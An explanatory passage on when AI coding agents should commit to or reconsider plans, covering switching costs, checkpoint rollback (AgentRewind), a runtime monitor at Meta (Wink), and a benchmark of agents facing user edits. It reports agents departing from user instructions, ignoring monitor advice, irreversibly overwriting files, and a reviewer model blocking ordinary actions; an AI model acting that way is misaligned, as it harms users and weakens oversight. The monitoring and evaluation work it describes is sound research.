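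The rule helps only when the stakes differ. With the two servers at r = 0.9, an agent on B thinks 8.5 is at stake, but after moving to A it thinks only 3.5 is, so it would probably stay there. In a Death in Damascus case where both cities have the same payoffs, the stakes are equal, and the rule allows the traveller either to reconsider or not. Bales regards reconsidering as a habit, and therefore as outside what causal decision theory evaluates. But a developer chooses an agent's habits and can compare them by their results.

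### Bold and cautious agents

A bold agent finishes its current plan before considering another, while a cautious agent reconsiders before every action. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared the two in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and the agent scores by reaching them before they disappear. They found that committing to a plan can improve performance.

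Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a more complex Tileworld, with 14 degrees of commitment, 11 rates of change and 51 runs of each combination. The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate, though at the slowest and fastest rates the difference was small enough to be chance. Its advantage grew, peaked and then shrank as the world changed faster. When little changes, an agent has few distractions to filter out and enough time to think about them. With faster change, time spent thinking does more harm, so commitment helps more, until missed opportunities begin to offset the benefit.

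In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge varied the time it takes to make a plan. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When every plan took four time steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most, because it made a new plan after each move.

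Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decides at each step whether to reconsider. It keeps its current target if:

distance to the target < average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes

If the average distance is 10 and two new holes have probably appeared since it last deliberated, the agent keeps a target 3 steps away and reconsiders one 8 steps away. When planning took no time, it beat both fixed agents at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent and made far fewer moves. It had a large advantage because the researchers told it how often holes appear.

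This suggests that a software agent's level of commitment should depend on how quickly its surroundings change. An agent working alone on its own copy of the code can reconsider its plans rarely, while one that shares files with other people should do so more often. The grid is simpler than real software work, though, because abandoning a hole wastes only the steps already taken. Abandoning a database migration halfway can leave a partly changed database that someone has to repair.

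### How large a switching cost should be

A simple way to make an agent more committed is to charge it for switching. Suppose that in Death in Damascus survival is worth 10 and death 0 in both cities, and that Death predicts the traveller's choice with accuracy r. Once the traveller has chosen a city, he expects to find Death there with probability r:

Keep the choice: 10(1 − r)

Switch: 10r

Apparent gain from switching: 10r − 10(1 − r) = 10(2r − 1)

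At r = 0.6 the apparent gain from switching is 2, so any switching penalty above 2 makes the man keep his first choice. If Death predicts his final choice, he loses nothing by keeping the first one, because he can expect 4 from either city however often he changes his mind. If the penalty were only 0.5 per switch, he would keep switching, and after eight switches the penalties would cancel out the whole 4.

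The necessary penalty rises quickly with accuracy, to 8 at r = 0.9 and 10 at r = 1. A penalty of 10 equals the value of survival and would block almost any change.

Even at r = 0.6, the switching cost does harm when it blocks a justified change. Suppose the agent learns of a better method with a real gain of 1.5. The switching cost must be above 2 to stop the oscillation but below 1.5 to allow this change. No single value does both, because the illusory gain is larger than the real one. Whether a cost above 2 is worthwhile depends on how common oscillation and justified changes are. If 5 runs in 100 oscillate and waste 6 each, it saves 30. If 30 of the same 100 runs contain a justified change worth 1.5, it loses 45.

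Rules that depend on the kind of change can work better. One such rule penalises only a return to an option that the agent has already dropped. The traveller then switches once and stays, and the agent can adopt the better method without penalty. But the rule also penalises an agent that rightly restores an old version of a file. Another rule requires a new observation before any switch, and the agent's own leaning doesn't count as one. This immediately stops the traveller's switching and still allows the change to the better method. But it also prevents an agent from switching when it has found a mistake in its own reasoning, and it would hamper the worker in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, who should sometimes change approach without a new observation.

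### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each remedy in the table suits a particular cause, and most do little for the others.

| Cause | Remedy | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost history | Record of tried actions and their results | Cheap, and gives the agent back its evidence | A bare list may not be enough, and blocking every repeat stops valid reruns |
| Good work overwritten | Checkpoint | Recovers the work in one step | Something has to identify which states are worth saving |
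| Preference cycle | One comparison of all options | Ends the chase from one option to the next | Adding or dropping an option can change the winner |
| No ratifiable option | Random draw, made once | Can earn more than either fixed choice | Fails if someone predicts the draw or copies share a seed |
| Plan that later steps reject | Fixed policy | Needs no deliberation during the run | Ignores evidence the designer did not foresee |
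| Cause unknown | Step limit | Caps the bill | Also ends runs that were about to succeed |

A remedy may fail if it doesn't address the cause of the fault. If an agent has no ratifiable option, a checkpoint only returns it to the same unstable choice. If a model repeats calls that are still in its context, a better record of them won't help much, though training such as DeLoop might.

### Returning to a checkpoint

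A checkpoint would have saved the five correct patches that Kim and colleagues recovered. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to return to one. Each time the program calls the model, it saves the prompt and the files in the working folder. The model has two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints and what happened after each, and the other returns to a chosen checkpoint. Before going back, the model writes a note about what failed and what to try instead. The program then restores the files and prompt together and adds the note, without rerunning the earlier commands.

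The researchers tested it on 82 long engineering tasks, each with between 5 and 12 hidden requirements. After each submission, an automatic evaluator described the first requirement that the work did not meet. A run ended when the agent met all of them, or when five submissions in a row failed on the same one. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| What happens after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
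|---|---|---|
| Agent continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Agent continues, and a second model reviews every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Agent starts again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Agent may return to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Only the gap between 43.1% and 51.2% is small enough that chance could explain it.

In one task, the agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of them deliberately malformed. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent that continued from there made new malformed files, but they did not match the originals. The agent that started over recovered the original files but lost its library repairs each time, and had not finished after 26 restarts. The agent with checkpoints returned to the moment before the mistake,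 kept its repairs and completed the task.

Zhuang and colleagues continued each of 50 failed runs twice, starting from identical copies of the prompt and files. The agent completed 8% of the runs when it could only go forward and 30% when it could go back. It received a message asking for a different approach in both cases, so the message alone doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of tasks with no way of going back. With the full system minus restored files, it solved 43.9%, minus the note 51.2%, and minus the restored prompt 65.9%. So the program has to restore the files along with the prompt, and an agent without the note may repeat its mistake. An operator who can restore only the prompt is probably better off not returning the agent to an earlier point.

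The tasks suit this method well. Many involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, and when the agent goes wrong, it gets feedback from the evaluator that rarely comes so promptly in real work. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, where the method scored 83.1% and continuing scored 78.7%, a difference of about four tasks. There were also no limits on time, steps or tokens, so an agent working under tight limits might gain less.

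### Actions that cannot be undone

AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder. It can't recall an email, cancel a payment or reverse a request to another company's service. It also misses some things inside the folder, including the version history of a project kept at its top level.

When an agent can undo an action, trying it is often the easiest way to find out whether it works, but the agent has to think through an irreversible action beforehand. Suppose a check costs $1 and lowers the chance of a mistake from 5% to 1%. The check is worth doing only if a mistake costs more than $1 / 0.04 = $25. A bad edit that costs $2 to undo is not worth checking for in advance, but deleting a customer's only copy of its data is.

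The order of actions matters too. In another of the tasks, an agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover work that colleagues lost when someone deleted their branches. Thoroughly removing the passwords also permanently erases any work that no branch points to, so the agent can do both only if it recovers the work first.

Reviewing only irreversible actions is better than reviewing every action. In the results above, GPT-5.4 solved only 34.1% of tasks when a small second model could block any action it judged unsafe. The reviewer also blocked actions whenever it failed or its reply was unreadable. GPT-5.4 mini did about as well with the reviewer as without it. An operator could keep most of the protection with less harm to performance by requiring review only for a short list of actions, such as payments, deletions outside the working folder and messages to people.

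An irreversible action also ends any oscillation, but it commits the agent to whichever option it happened to favour at that moment, so any random draw has to happen before the action.

### Interrupting an agent from outside

An agent that is stuck may not notice that it should go back. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors coding agents at Meta while engineers use them. At fixed intervals, a second model reads the run so far and looks for loops, failed tool calls and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds one, the system adds advice to the agent's prompt, such as a suggestion to reuse a file it has already read. The agent keeps working during the check, so there is no delay, but the advice can arrive late. Unlike the live monitor for SWE-agent, Wink deletes nothing from the record.

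Before testing the advice, the researchers ran the detector on about 43,000 sessions. It found at least one of these problems in 29% of the sessions and loops in 5%. A newer model didn't necessarily loop less, as the loop rate was 2.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.6% for the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

The Wink paper reports that agents recovered in 91% of sessions that needed one intervention and 79% of sessions with several, while the rate for loops was 74%. An agent counted as recovered if a model judged that the problem did not return in the next 15 steps. There was no comparison group, and some agents recovered before the advice arrived, so the figures don't show how many recoveries Wink caused.

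A separate trial gives a better estimate because the detector ran on all the sessions but gave advice in only some. It found a problem in 18.6% of checks without advice and 15.1% with advice, a reduction of about a fifth. The researchers treated the roughly 8,000 checks as independent, but the checks came from fewer than 1,500 sessions, so the result is less certain than their test implies.

Nanda and colleagues then ran a 15-day experiment on live traffic, with Wink switched on for half of it. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. Modest effects are to be expected when most sessions have no problem to fix. The experiment did not measure whether the agents completed more tasks, and an agent that gives up early also uses fewer tokens. Of the failed recoveries the researchers read, 37% involved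 an agent ignoring the advice and 22% an agent stopping too soon.

### Agents that will not change course

Limits on reconsideration can make an agent reconsider too little. An agent that keeps to its plan may fail to notice that someone has changed the code it is working on, or may leave a harmful change in place because removing it looks like undoing progress. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, using a method called SWE-Touch.

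Researchers gave nine models 200 software faults to repair. When an agent reached the relevant code, a program made a small edit there, usually with a message presenting it as the user's work. The edit was about seven lines long and looked plausible, but it conflicted with the repair. They confirmed the conflict by checking that the tests still failed when they combined the edit with a known correct fix. The program could apply the edit up to three times, so an agent that removed it might have to remove it again.

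The models' average solve rate fell by 7.7 percentage points with these edits. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7, which ranked third when working alone, fell to eighth. Seven of the models were also tested with harmless edits, which lowered their average by only 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 for the edits that conflicted with the task.

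Tan and colleagues then examined failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved without the edits. In 63.3% of these runs, the conflicting code was still active at the end. Models that revised or removed the edit more often tended to lose less. However, an agent that removed the edit still had to write a correct replacement. Claude Opus 4.8 revised or removed the edit in 79% of its failed runs, and its most common fault was a wrong replacement.

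Leaving a user's edit alone can be reasonable, since the user may know something the agent doesn't. In many real settings the agent should ask, but in this experiment it had nobody to ask, and the tests determined what was correct. Still, the experiment shows how a limit on reversals could do damage. An agent that removes the same harmful edit three times is acting correctly, but this looks like oscillation in its log, and a rule allowing only one reversal would force it to leave the fault in.

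### An acceptance test with paired cases

Counting reversals before and after a change can't show whether a limit works, because an agent that never reverses anything would get a perfect score. The test needs cases in which reversing is right and an equal number in which it is wrong. The simplest way to get them is in pairs that start from the same saved state and differ in one observation:

| Point in the run | Reversing is right | Reversing is wrong |
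|---|---|---|
| After the agent's own edit | Tests show that it broke a working feature | Tests show that it fixed one error and exposed another |
| After a review | The reviewer supplies a failing test | The reviewer says only that the plan "looks wrong" |
| After a user's edit | The edit breaks the repair | An edit of the same size leaves the repair intact |
| While a job runs | The job has crashed | The job is slow but still running |
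| After choosing a server | The server has gone offline | Nothing has changed since the choice |

In the third row, reversing means removing the user's edit. Where possible, tests should confirm which answer is right, as they did in SWE-Touch. Two people should label the other cases separately and drop any they disagree on.

The investigator then calculates two error rates:

missed reversals = cases where the agent wrongly stayed ÷ cases where reversing was right

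needless reversals = cases where the agent wrongly reversed ÷ cases where reversing was wrong

Task success and cost should come from a separate set of ordinary tasks, since the paired cases contain far more difficult moments than normal work does. These invented results for three versions of an agent, each tested on 100 pairs, show why all four numbers are necessary:

| Version | Missed reversals | Needless reversals | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
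|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10% | 40% | 62% | $1.00 |
| High switching cost | 45% | 5% | 58% | $0.70 |
| New observation required | 14% | 12% | 65% | $0.75 |

The first two versions each make 50 errors in 200 cases, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The switching penalty also looks successful if only needless reversals and spending are measured, but the agent now misses nearly half of the changes it should make.

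The rates also need weighting, because the two kinds of case are rarely equally common in use. Suppose reversing is right at 1 decision in 10, a missed reversal counts as a loss of 10, and a needless one counts as a loss of 2. Over 100 decisions, the agent with no limit loses 10 × 0.10 × 10 + 90 × 0.40 × 2 = 82. The switching cost reduces the loss to 54, and the rule requiring a new observation reduces it to about 36. If a missed reversal counted as a much larger loss, having no limit would do better than the switching cost.

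Small tests are too imprecise for such comparisons. If an agent misses 2 reversals in 20, its true miss rate could be from 3% to 30%, while 10 misses in 100 narrow the range to between 6% and 17%. Each case also needs several runs. In the main comparison by Zhuang and colleagues, three runs of the same task with the same model and strategy all ended the same way only 75% of the time, even at temperature zero.

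The operator should decide on acceptable error rates before running the test, and hold back some of the pairs while adjusting the limits. The operator can then use those pairs to recheck the limits whenever the model changes, because a limit that suited a model that reconsidered too often may be too strict for its successor.
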